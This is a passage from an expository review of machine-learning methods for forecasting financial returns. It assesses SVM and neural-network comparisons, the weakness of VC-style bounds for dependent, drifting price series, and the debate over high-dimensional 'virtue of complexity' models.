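Three more flexible methods, all built from decision trees, scored between 52.8% and 61.2%. These methods had a different task, forecasting the price, from which Chen derived the direction, so the comparison does not show that low capacity helped. A standard decision tree cannot forecast a price higher than any in its training data, and the three methods correctly predicted only 25% to 52% of the actual rises. The study included neither an SVM nor a neural network. Its results do show that a lead of almost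 three percentage points over 799 days may not be statistically significant, as the McNemar test gave p = 0.076 for a gap of that size between two of the tree methods.

*Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Ersan, Nishioka and Scherp, 2019) used much more data than the early studies. It covers forecasts of daily and hourly returns of the German DAX 30 and the S&P 500 from January 2004 to March 2015. Each method trained on a window of recent data and forecast the period after it, and then the window moved forward. The table gives averages over 15 combinations of window length and forecast period length. "Sign" is the share of forecasts with the right sign, and directional symmetry is defined as in the Asian study.

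| Data | Measure | SVM | Network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX 30, daily | Sign | 49.9% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| DAX 30, daily | Directional symmetry | 50.8% | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| S&P 500, daily | Sign | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| S&P 500, daily | Directional symmetry | 51.7% | 53.8% | 54.4% |
| DAX 30, hourly | Sign | 50.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| S&P 500, hourly | Sign | 50.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

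On daily data, no method predicted the sign better than a coin toss, allowing for a standard error of about one percentage point. The network still scored 61.6% on directional symmetry for the DAX, which again suggests that a forecaster with no skill can score well on this measure.

The hourly data contain 37,160 observations for the DAX and 61,085 for the S&P 500, enough to detect very small effects. The SVM's sign scores are more than two standard errors above 50% on both indices, and about half a percentage point above the network's. This result gives some support to the SVM, but both indices rose over the period, so a forecaster who usually predicted a rise might also have scored slightly above 50%.

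The comparison is weak evidence about capacity control, however, because Ersan and colleagues tuned neither method. They took C = 100 and the other settings from earlier work, since a search would have needed too much computing. Their network used linear units, and a chain of linear functions is itself linear, so its eight hidden units added no flexibility. In effect, they compared a kernel machine with a linear regression. On daily data, the SVM's mean squared error was about twice the variance of the returns, much worse than forecasting the average every day and worse than either of the other two methods. Nearest neighbours, which has infinite VC dimension, did best in a simulated trading test.

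They chose linear units partly to avoid leaking a little information about the test period into the training data. Many studies cause this leak by rescaling all their data to a fixed range before splitting it, because the rescaling depends on the highest and lowest values in the whole sample. Ersan and colleagues list the Singapore studies among their examples. The leak affects SVMs and neural networks alike, so it matters more for claims that prices are predictable than for comparisons between the two methods.

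### Pooling the published results

*Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Algorithms in Financial Market Forecasting* (Ryll and Seidens, 2019) collected 2,085 performance figures from 225 experiments in 170 peer-reviewed papers. Because the studies used different markets, periods, performance measures, trading rules and validation procedures, it ranked the methods within each experiment instead of averaging their scores. Excluding ties, ordinary neural networks ranked above SVMs in 34% of the experiments that compared the two, so SVMs came out ahead about twice as often.

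Ryll and Seidens' count of wins is the broadest evidence in favour of SVMs in finance, and it deserves some weight, but it repeats any bias the original experiments share. Researchers who propose an SVM have reason to tune it carefully and treat the network as a benchmark, as Cao and Tay did in 2001. Ersan and colleagues mention the "file drawer" problem, in which researchers leave insignificant results unpublished. Ryll and Seidens also count every combination of study, asset and measure separately, so one paper with several assets and measures contributes many entries that are not independent.

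They also found that recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, did better on average than both SVMs and ordinary networks. They attribute this to recurrent networks' ability to exploit patterns over time. A recurrent network trained by gradient descent has no more built-in capacity control than an ordinary one, so if their explanation is right, how well the available functions suited the data mattered more than the principle for choosing among them.

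The design of a test can also change its outcome. Hsu, Lessmann and colleagues (2016), in *Bridging the divide in financial market forecasting*, ran a large benchmark to find out why machine-learning researchers report accurate forecasts while financial economists doubt that prices are predictable. The best machine-learning methods beat the best econometric ones, but measured accuracy also depended on the market's maturity, the forecast horizon and how the researcher assessed the model.

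Testing over many periods makes results more reliable. Wang trained on three years of data and tested on the next, and repeated this seven times for the Korean and Hong Kong markets. His main finding was that adding summaries of how the individual stocks had moved improved both the SVM and the network. He fixed C at 100 because earlier studies had used it, so the experiment did not test capacity control either.

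*Autoregressive short-term prediction of turning points using support vector regression* (2012) drew 300 tasks at random from 50 years of the Dow Jones index, each with 504 days for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing. These tasks cover far more market conditions than a single hold-out period. However, the test periods add up to 18,000 days and the whole series has only 12,585, so some must overlap. Sixty validation days are also very few for choosing settings. A hit ratio over 60 days has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the choice between two similar settings would be close to random.

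### Recent experiments

Selecting models by their scores is still common. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (2025) trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven data sets and five architectures. Their accuracies ranged from 44.06% to 57.04% and averaged 50.43%. The paper then kept only the nine models that scored above 52%, which averaged 54.68%. Its stated reason is that models below the threshold add more noise than signal.

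Coin tosses would give similar scores. If 35 people each guessed the direction of the market at random on 280 days, their scores should average 50% and range from about 44% to 56%. About nine should score above 52%, and those nine should average almost 54%. The selected models' 54.68% is therefore little evidence of skill if the filter used the same days as the reported scores. Testing the models on new data would show whether they have skill, since lucky guessers would fall back to about 50%.

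Other recent studies are more cautious. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared linear regression with two types of recurrent network on the closing level of the S&P 500. The differences between the methods were small compared with the variation between training runs. The paper recommends formal significance tests and several test windows for future work, and warns that the trend dominates a series of price levels. There, a forecast that repeats yesterday's close looks very accurate on a chart although it predicts nothing.

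Unlike the SVM comparisons, *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) varied the size of a network while using the same kind of model. It studied convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, rather than an index. It tested a small and a large network against a random walk in three successive half-years, averaging the forecasts from five training runs. The table shows how much lower each network's squared error was than the random walk's, with negative figures where it was higher.

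| Test period | Trading days | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 124 | 0.45% (p = 0.41) | 0.48% (p = 0.32) |
| First half of 2025 | 116 | −0.35% (p = 0.61) | −0.42% (p = 0.64) |
| Second half of 2025 | 125 | −0.78% (p = 0.21) | −2.38% (p = 0.07) |

A test on 2024 alone would have shown both networks beating the random walk. Network size made almost no difference in the first two periods. The large network did clearly worse than the small one only in the second half of 2025, when the random walk's typical error was about 50% higher than before. This could have been caused by too much capacity or by a change in the market that made the patterns in the training data misleading, and a single 125-day window is not enough to distinguish between them.

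## Whether the theory applies to price series

A change in the market may partly explain the large network's poor results on Chinese convertible bonds in late 2025. The VC bound does not allow for such a change, because it holds only for independent draws from one fixed distribution. Price series meet neither condition, which is a problem for the fifth premise, that a lower bound means better predictions in practice. Even if prices met both conditions, the bound would guarantee almost nothing at the sample sizes used in the financial studies. Theorists have derived versions for dependent and drifting data, but these usually guarantee even less, and some of the quantities in them cannot be measured.

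### Overlapping targets and drifting markets

Cao and Tay used five-day price changes as targets and started a new one each day, so neighbouring targets share four of their five daily returns. If daily returns are independent, the correlation between targets is 0.8 when they are one day apart and 0.6 when they are two days apart, and it reaches zero only at five days.

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) describes the effective sample size as a classical measure of the information lost to correlation. For an average, the usual formula divides the number of observations by 1 + 2(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 5. So 1,000 overlapping changes give about as precise an estimate of the average change as 200 separate ones. Kim's next-day targets do not overlap, but his indicators do, because today's five-day average shares four of its five prices with yesterday's.

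Tay and Cao open their 2002 paper on futures by calling financial series non-stationary, with a distribution that is "changing over the time". They then cite the SRM bound as the reason to expect SVMs to generalise better, and on the next page they describe the training data as "drawn independently and identically". Their experiment is evidence against that description, because the SVM forecast better when recent days counted for more. If the days were independent draws from one distribution, their order would not matter.

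### The bound at the size of the studies

Suppose both conditions hold anyway, and the forecaster uses a linear rule to predict only the direction of the price. The rule's VC dimension is one more than the number of inputs. The table gives the capacity term from Burges's version of the bound with η = 0.05. The last column roughly allows for overlapping targets by counting only one day in five.

| Study | Inputs | Training days | Capacity term | Capacity term, one day in five |
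|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Tay, S&P 500 | 5 | about 500 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Tay and Cao, three futures | 5 | 907 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Cao and Tay, five futures | 5 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Kim, Korean index | 12 | 1,637 | 0.23 | – |

With Kim's data, a linear rule needs a training error below about 0.27 for the bound to be better than guessing. The SVM that did best on his hold-out days had a training error of 0.35. A linear rule with the same training error would have a bound of 0.59, which is worse than guessing.

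The SVMs in these studies used Gaussian kernels rather than linear rules, and if C is unrestricted, such a machine has no finite VC dimension to put in the formula. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound does apply if ‖w‖ is limited, but with 1,637 examples and a training error of 0.35, it can fall below one half only if that limit is under about 1.2. Leaving aside the threshold b, the machine's outputs would then be so small that many correctly classified days would also have slack, which would raise the bound again.

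### Why noise makes most days support vectors

The leave-one-out bound depends on the share of training points that are support vectors, which is usually large on noisy data. Suppose that prices rise on 55% of training days and fall on the rest, and that the trained SVM always predicts a rise. Every fall is then a training error, so its multiplier αᵢ is at the maximum, C. The multipliers of the rises must add up to the same total as those of the falls, and none can exceed C, so at least as many rises as falls must be support vectors. At least 90% of the days are therefore support vectors, and the bound is at least 0.90 for a rule that is wrong 45% of the time.

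The same happens in regression. In the S&P 500 study, the tolerance ε was 0.001, while the rescaled target had a standard deviation of roughly 0.45. If the target is approximately normal and the machine starts from a constant forecast, only about one day in 500 lies within the tolerance. Almost all the remaining days need their own corrections, which makes them support vectors.

Tay and Cao reported that their modified SVM had fewer support vectors than the standard one, and took this as a sign of better generalisation. The count may be misleading, because their method caps the multipliers for old days near zero. An old day outside the tolerance is still a support vector, but a program that rounds tiny multipliers to zero will not count it.

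Overlapping targets also undermine the leave-one-out argument, which treats the omitted day as a new case. When one day is left out, the days on either side stay in the training set, and their targets each include four of the five returns in the omitted day's target. The retrained machine is therefore tested on a target made up mostly of returns that were in its training data.

### Bounds for dependent series

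Before the finance papers appeared, *Structural Risk Minimization for Nonparametric Time Series Prediction* (Meir, 1997) extended SRM to time series that are stationary and mixing. Stationary means that the probabilities do not change over time, and mixing means that knowing the distant past is almost no help in predicting the future. The coefficient β(a) measures how much knowing the series up to today changes the probabilities of events at least a days ahead. A series is mixing if β(a) goes to zero as a grows.

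The proof cuts the series into 2μ blocks of a days each and sets every other block aside. The remaining μ blocks are nearly independent, because a gap of a days separates each from the next. The theory for independent draws then applies to these blocks, with 2μβ(a) added to the probability of failure. If β(a) falls exponentially, the best μ grows like the square root of the length of the series. Ignoring constants, 1,000 days then count as about 32 independent blocks.

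Meir's version of SRM penalises both the complexity of the functions and the number of past values they use. If one of the sets of functions contains the best predictor for a given number of past values, the method approaches it as fast as if the user had known the right set in advance. However, Meir had no useful bound on the error from ignoring older values.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh combined the same blocks with Rademacher complexity in 2009. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) quotes their bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and a series of length n = 2aμ, it is

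expected risk ≤ training error + 2 × (Rademacher complexity on μ points) + √[ln(1/(η − 4(μ − 1)β(a))) / (2μ)]

Each of Cao and Tay's examples uses prices from 20 days back to five days ahead, so examples 25 days apart share no returns if we ignore the smoothing. With blocks of 25 days, 1,000 training days give μ = 20. If daily returns are independent, β(25) is zero and the square-root term is 0.27, not counting capacity. With 20 examples and h = 6, the capacity term in the ordinary VC bound is 1.04.

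Real returns are not fully independent, because large moves tend to follow large moves. With μ = 20 and η = 0.05, the formula works only if β(25) is below 0.0007. The 2023 paper says that this coefficient is often unknown and hard to estimate from data.

McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2012), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, estimated β for the daily returns of IBM shares from 1962 to 2011. They forecast the size of each day's move, defined as the logarithm of the squared return. Their estimate of β was 0.017 at eight days and zero beyond that, which they presumed was too low. After dropping days without a price change, they counted the 12,541 observations as 538 effective ones, or 658 for the simplest model. Their risk bounds hold with 95% confidence.

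| Model | Training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility (volatility changes gradually) | 1.44 | 15.92 |
| Autoregression on the last two values | 1.49 | 15.00 |
| Average of the whole series | 1.51 | 12.63 |

SRM selects the average, and McDonald and colleagues conclude that the volatility model is probably overfitting. That conclusion is doubtful, because fitting three parameters to 538 independent observations would normally lower the training error by less than 1%, and the volatility model lowered it by 5%. SRM would have ranked the autoregression below the average even if the autoregression's training error had been zero, because its capacity term alone is 13.51. The Akaike information criterion, a standard rule that also penalises extra parameters, ranked the three models in the opposite order.

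They also tried a standard macroeconomic model on 245 quarters of US data. The effective sample size was at most about 25, and the bound was 2.29, about 50 times the training error of 0.046. They add in a footnote that their method of estimating β works only if the series is mixing, an assumption that "cannot be verified".

*Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (Yuan, 2025) bounds the risk of a forecasting rule using only its observed losses, so β does not appear in the bound's width. The method adds up the losses in blocks and measures how much the totals vary, so correlation between neighbouring losses widens the bound. In simulations with 3,000 to 10,000 observations, the bound held in more than 95% of samples. It still requires a stationary series in which dependence fades as observations get further apart, and the rule has to be fixed before the losses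 are observed. The method could therefore put a margin of error on a hold-out score, but it does not replace the capacity term for a rule chosen by training.

### Bounds that allow for drift

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, drop both stationarity and mixing. They bound the expected loss on the next observation, given the history that has actually occurred. Each past day t gets a weight qₜ, and with high probability every function in the set satisfies

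expected loss tomorrow ≤ Σ qₜ × (loss on day t) + disc(q) + terms that grow with capacity and with √(Σ qₜ²)

The discrepancy, disc(q), measures drift. It is the largest amount by which any function in the set has an expected loss tomorrow above the weighted average of its expected losses on past days. It is zero for independent draws from one distribution if the weights add up to one.

Unlike the ordinary SRM bound, this bound gives a reason for Tay and Cao's weighting. At its most extreme, their scheme uses only the latest half of the 907 training days, which raises √(Σ qₜ²) from 0.033 to 0.047. This is worthwhile if the discrepancy falls enough to offset the increase.

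A forecaster can estimate only part of the discrepancy, by comparing the last 20 days with the rest of the history. The difference between those days and tomorrow can't be measured in advance. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore assume that the market changes little between the last few days and the next one, and they explain that learning is impossible without some such assumption. They cite a 1996 result of Barve and Long for independent draws from a drifting distribution. If the distribution can shift by γ per step, in total variation distance, no learning method can guarantee an error below about (hγ)^(1/3). For h = 6 and γ = 0.001, that is 0.18, ignoring constants.

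They also derive a bound for SVM regression, which includes a term for how much the forecasts can change when one training example changes. With a Gaussian kernel and equal weights, this term equals 2C. Cao and Tay used C = 10 in the S&P 500 study, so the term is 20, while the target lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Kernel ridge regression, which has the same penalty but uses squared loss, has the same bound apart from a constant factor in this term. As with independent data, the theory gives little reason to prefer the SVM.

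The algorithm that Kuznetsov and Mohri built from their theory chooses the weights and the forecasting function together. It had a significantly lower error than ARIMA, a family of classical linear models, on five of eight real series, and there was no significant difference on the other three. The five were all currencies or commodities. In simulations with drift, the algorithm did even better when given the true discrepancies instead of estimates. This is good evidence that allowing for drift helps, but the experiment does not compare SVMs with neural networks, because the baseline was ARIMA.

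Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, apply similar ideas to stock returns. Their bound on the excess error of a model trained on the last k periods combines the error of the best function in the set, a Rademacher-type capacity term that shrinks as k grows, and the largest distance between today's distribution and any in the training window. They prove that no method can avoid an error of the order of this distance in the worst case.

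In their simplest example there is one observation per period, the true relationship is a line plus a wave of height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η each period. Here η is the speed of drift, not a failure rate. Without constants, the bounds are

linear functions: γ² + 1/k + kη

kernel functions: k^(−2/3) + kη

If η is 0.0001, the best window for linear functions is 100 periods, with a bound of γ² + 0.02. For the more flexible kernel functions, the best window is about 250 periods and the bound is 0.05. The linear functions therefore have the lower bound unless γ² exceeds about 0.03. Drift limits the amount of useful data, which favours low capacity even when a long history is available.

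Capponi and colleagues found this pattern in the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. In the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, a penalised linear regression trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on the whole history in more than half of the industries. Their theory still assumes independence between periods, and an investor cannot read the distance between distributions off prices. They choose a model by comparing candidates on past data rather than by using the bound, and they choose the look-back window separately for each comparison. This gave an out-of-sample R² (the reduction in squared error relative to always forecasting zero) of 0.049, 14% higher than the best fixed window.

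### Ranking models with an empty bound

A supporter of SRM can accept that the bound gives no useful guarantee for prices and still use it to choose between models, as Burges did with a loose bound for handwritten digits. *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a related argument for time series. It concedes that correlation over time violates the independence assumption, but relies on the bounds being conservative enough to allow for a smaller effective sample. It also treats each stretch of training data as stationary, arguing that conditions change much more slowly than measurements arrive, and gives weather as an example. Stationarity is harder to defend for daily prices, since 1,000 observations take four years to collect.

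A bound can hold by a wide margin and still rank models incorrectly. For example, a linear and a quadratic rule on five inputs have VC dimensions of 6 and 21. With 1,000 independent examples, SRM prefers the quadratic rule only if it lowers the training error by more than 13 percentage points. With 200 examples, the reduction must exceed 24 points. The choice therefore depends on the effective sample size, even for a reader who ignores the bound's absolute value. The IBM example is more extreme because the penalty outweighed any possible improvement in fit.

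To support SRM as a guide, someone would have to repeat Burges's experiment on prices, using the bound to choose the kernel width and C for each of many training periods. The forecasts for the next period would have to be about as accurate as those from settings chosen by validation. To support the claim that SVMs beat networks, they would also need bounds for both methods, and the method with the lower bound would have to forecast better in most periods. The main financial comparisons cannot provide this evidence, because none of them used a bound to choose settings.

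## Forecasting returns with more parameters than observations

Some finance researchers have argued since 2022 for large models, although noise and drift both seem to favour small ones. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) forecast the US stock market with up to 12,000 parameters and as few as 12 months of training data. They reported that performance rose with the number of parameters, and advised analysts to use the largest model they can compute. Critics have since traced most of the reported gains to a much simpler trading rule.

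### Twelve months and 12,000 features

Kelly and colleagues used 15 standard monthly predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates and the previous month's return, for 1926 to 2020. To add parameters without adding information, they generated random features. Each pair of features takes a weighted sum of the predictors x, with random weights ω, and passes it through a sine and a cosine:

sin(2ω·x), cos(2ω·x)

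As in Belkin and colleagues' double-descent experiment, training adjusts only the weights β on the features S. The method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty z on the squared weights:

(1/T) Σ (R − β·S)² + z‖β‖²

Each month they fitted β to the latest T months, forecast the next month's return R, and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They did this for 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results.

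The main measure is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by its volatility. The information ratio is calculated the same way, but only for the part of the return that a constant holding of the market can't explain. R² again compares the model's squared errors with those of always forecasting zero. The table gives results for z = 1,000.

| Training window | Inputs to the ridge regression | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
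|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | 15 predictors | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | 15 predictors | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With 12 months of data, the 15 predictors had about the same Sharpe and information ratios as the 12,000 features. The penalty mattered far more than the number of predictors. Without it, the 15-predictor model had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11 and an R² of −9,764%. The 12,000 features had a clearer advantage in the longer windows, where their information ratio was about twice as high. Their worst losses were also smaller.

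The theory behind the experiment assumes that many signals each contribute a little predictability, and that the model includes only some of them. Adding features brings the model closer to the true relationship but makes its weights harder to estimate. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the best penalty for each number of features, the expected R² and Sharpe ratio both rise as features are added. This result depends on the smaller models omitting some of the true signals. When Kelly and colleagues compared models that each contained all the true signals, simpler ones did better.

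They also argue that a negative R² doesn't necessarily make a forecast useless. If every forecast is ten times too large, R² will be very poor, but the Sharpe ratio will be the same as if the forecasts were the right size. *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* (Guo and Wachter, 2026) supports this point without a complex model. Its strategies bought or sold the market according to the level of a single predictor, and earned significantly positive returns on average after adjusting for market exposure, although the predictors typically have a negative R².

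### What the penalty does to capacity

The effective capacity that Guyon and colleagues calculated for digit classifiers, Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + z), also applies here, with vᵢ now the mean square of the features along axis i. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and adds one for an unpenalised intercept. By this count, a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of 10⁹ has an effective capacity of 1, while one with 15 features and no penalty has 16.

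With 12 training months, the data can vary along at most 12 axes, so at most 12 terms of the sum are above zero. Suppose we scale the features so that their mean squares always add up to 1, and suppose this total is spread evenly over the 12 axes. Each vᵢ is then 1/12. With z = 0.1, the effective capacity is 5.5 whether there are 12 features or 12 million, and it is lower if the spread is uneven.

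Kelly and colleagues instead rescale each feature to the same variance, so the total variance grows with the number of features. The next table assumes that every feature has a mean square of 1 and that the spread is again even.

| Features | Each vᵢ | Effective capacity, z = 1,000 | Effective capacity, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.01 | 12 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 6.0 | 12 |
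| 120,000 | 10,000 | 10.9 | 12 |

Even 120,000 features can't raise the effective capacity above 12. If one axis accounts for 90% of the total, 12,000 features have an effective capacity of only 2. In this example, going from 12 features to 12,000 under a heavy penalty raises the model's capacity from almost none to a moderate amount, which is compatible with SRM.

The theorem is also compatible with SRM, because it compares models only after choosing the best penalty for each, which sets the model's effective capacity. It does contradict the practice of counting parameters, which Vapnik also rejected. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) cites a 2025 result of Shen and Xiu which suggests that the penalty is essential for forecasting returns. They found that when signals are weak, high-dimensional ridge regression beats a forecast of zero only if the penalty does not shrink towards zero.

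However, SRM does not explain why the forecasts worked. With 12 examples, the capacity term for predicting direction is 0.84 even if the VC dimension is 1, so no training result could guarantee better predictions than coin tossing.

### Nagel's timing rule

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. He focuses on the version with almost no penalty. When there are more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, with weights that depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble the current ones.

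With thousands of random features, this measure of resemblance approximates a Gaussian kernel, exp(−2‖x − x′‖²). The model therefore differs from SVM regression with that kernel mainly in its loss function. Given decades of data, such a method could find earlier periods that looked like the present and average the returns that followed.

A 12-month window contains no such periods. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the month most similar to the present is usually the latest one, and the most recent returns get the most weight. The result is momentum trading, which buys more after prices have risen. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months are less similar to the present, and the positions shrink.

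Nagel built a simple rule with both properties. It averages the past 12 monthly returns with weights proportional to 12, 11, 10, down to 1, then divides by the average variance of the predictors. The rule is not fitted to returns. He compared it with the 12,000-feature model on the actual data and on two altered versions. The table gives information ratios, with t-statistics in brackets (values beyond about 2 are significant at the 5% level).

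| Data | 12,000 features | Timing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.255 (2.42) | 0.388 (3.68) |
| Actual, after allowing for the timing rule | 0.100 (0.95) | – |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.193 (−1.84) | −0.432 (−4.10) |
| Predictors with the signs of their shocks flipped at random | 0.228 (2.16) | 0.388 (3.68) |

In the altered returns, a rise tended to precede a fall, so a model that learned from its data should have sold after rises. The 12,000-feature model kept buying and lost money. The loss was just short of statistically significant, but the model showed no sign of the profit that learning should have produced. Flipping the signs of the predictors' shocks destroyed much of the information they might have contained, yet performance hardly changed. Nagel acknowledges that this test preserves changes in the predictors' volatility, which might help to forecast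 returns.

He also calculated how well such a model could do if returns depended on 12,000 uncorrelated signals. With 12 months of data and the noise level from Kelly and colleagues' numerical example, the best attainable annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.02. Even if returns contain no noise, it reaches only 0.10, far below the empirical figures of around 0.30. A simpler relationship would be easier to learn, but then the thousands of parameters would not explain the forecasts' success.

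### The missing intercept

Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the Sharpe ratios Kelly and colleagues reported, because they are averages over 1,000 separate strategies. Kilic (2026) reports in *Virtue or Mirage?* that Daniel Buncic traced the steady rise in performance to leaving out the regression's intercept and averaging the performance of the different draws instead of their forecasts. Kelly and Malamud replied to the objection about averaging that combining the forecasts of many small models produces a complex ensemble. This is a fair reply, since an average of 1,000 models with two features each is a function of 2,000 features.

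Guo, Huang and colleagues added the intercept, centred the features and averaged the forecasts over 100 draws. They compared the result with a benchmark that sets each month's position by the average return over the past 12 months. The last two columns below give t-statistics for 1931 to 2020, first for returns beyond those of the market, then for returns beyond those of both the market and this benchmark.

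| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | t, market | t, market and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | – | – |
| 12-month average (benchmark) | 0.52 | 0.35 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, z chosen by validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

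Every version, like the 12-month average, did well before 1975 but worse than holding the market afterwards. Guo and colleagues also tested the model by replacing each window of predictors with a block from a randomly chosen period. The model's Sharpe ratio with the real predictors was only at the 33rd percentile of its Sharpe ratios with the random blocks.

Test error can fall as features are added even when there is nothing to learn. If returns are pure noise with variance σ² and the features are uncorrelated, fitting the training data exactly adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the test error, where γ > 1 is the number of features per month. This equals the noise variance at γ = 2 and is a thousandth of it at γ = 1,001. The second fall in the double-descent curve therefore appears here only because the forecasts approach the historical average.

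Part of their evidence that the features have little predictive power is weaker than it looks. Validation chose the heaviest available penalty, 10⁹, in about 48% of months, and the median effective capacity was 2.49, including the intercept. But each choice was based on the error in a single validation month. If the forecast moves steadily towards the average as the penalty rises, the heaviest penalty will have the lowest error about half the time by chance.

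### The reply and tests in other markets

Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish "nominal" complexity, the number of features per observation, from "effective" complexity. According to Kilic, they hold that performance rises with nominal complexity only if the signal has a suitable strength and structure. This claim is narrower than the advice to always use the largest model.

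They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that changed as slowly as the real ones. These predictors did not reproduce the strategy's success, which seems to count against a mechanical explanation. Nagel replies that the artificial predictors' shocks had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing that his explanation requires. His own test kept the volatility pattern and reproduced the success. This makes his account more convincing for 12-month windows.

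Supporters also cite results beyond the US market index. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) report that changes in performance with complexity closely match their theory. In his lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) lists stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates among the markets with the same pattern. He adds that the findings are "not license to add arbitrary predictors" and recommends including all plausibly relevant ones.

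Kilic tested the method on eight currencies against the US dollar, with economic fundamentals as predictors. With 12,000 features and a penalty of z = 1,000, it did much better than unpenalised regression in short windows. However, the average R² across currencies, relative to forecasting no change, was never above zero at any penalty or window length. Three currencies did show significant gains over forecasting no change. A portfolio based on one set of fundamentals had a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40 with 120-month windows, but this result disappeared when Kilic added an intercept.

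Adding features may also soon stop helping. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) interprets the original results as showing no further gain beyond 10 features per observation in theory and 50 in the data. Its own experiments therefore use 600 features for 12 months of data.

### Networks for individual stocks

Large models had an earlier success with individual stocks. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks between 1957 and 2016. Networks with one, three and five hidden layers had out-of-sample R² values of 0.33%, 0.40% and 0.36%, so accuracy rose from one layer to three but was lower with five. The networks had more than 30,000 parameters, as Kelly notes, but training used a penalty on the weights and early stopping. The comparison did not include an SVM.

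Later work used far more factors, which are portfolios built from the characteristics of stocks. Antoine Didisheim and colleagues, including Kelly and Malamud, combined 130 characteristics into thousands of random features and built a factor from each. Nagel thinks their results with 12 months of training data may partly reflect momentum too, because a stock's recent characteristics usually resemble its current ones. But these models did substantially better with 360 months of data, whereas the 12-month window did best in the market-index experiment. He accepts the improvement with more data as a sign that the models learned something real.
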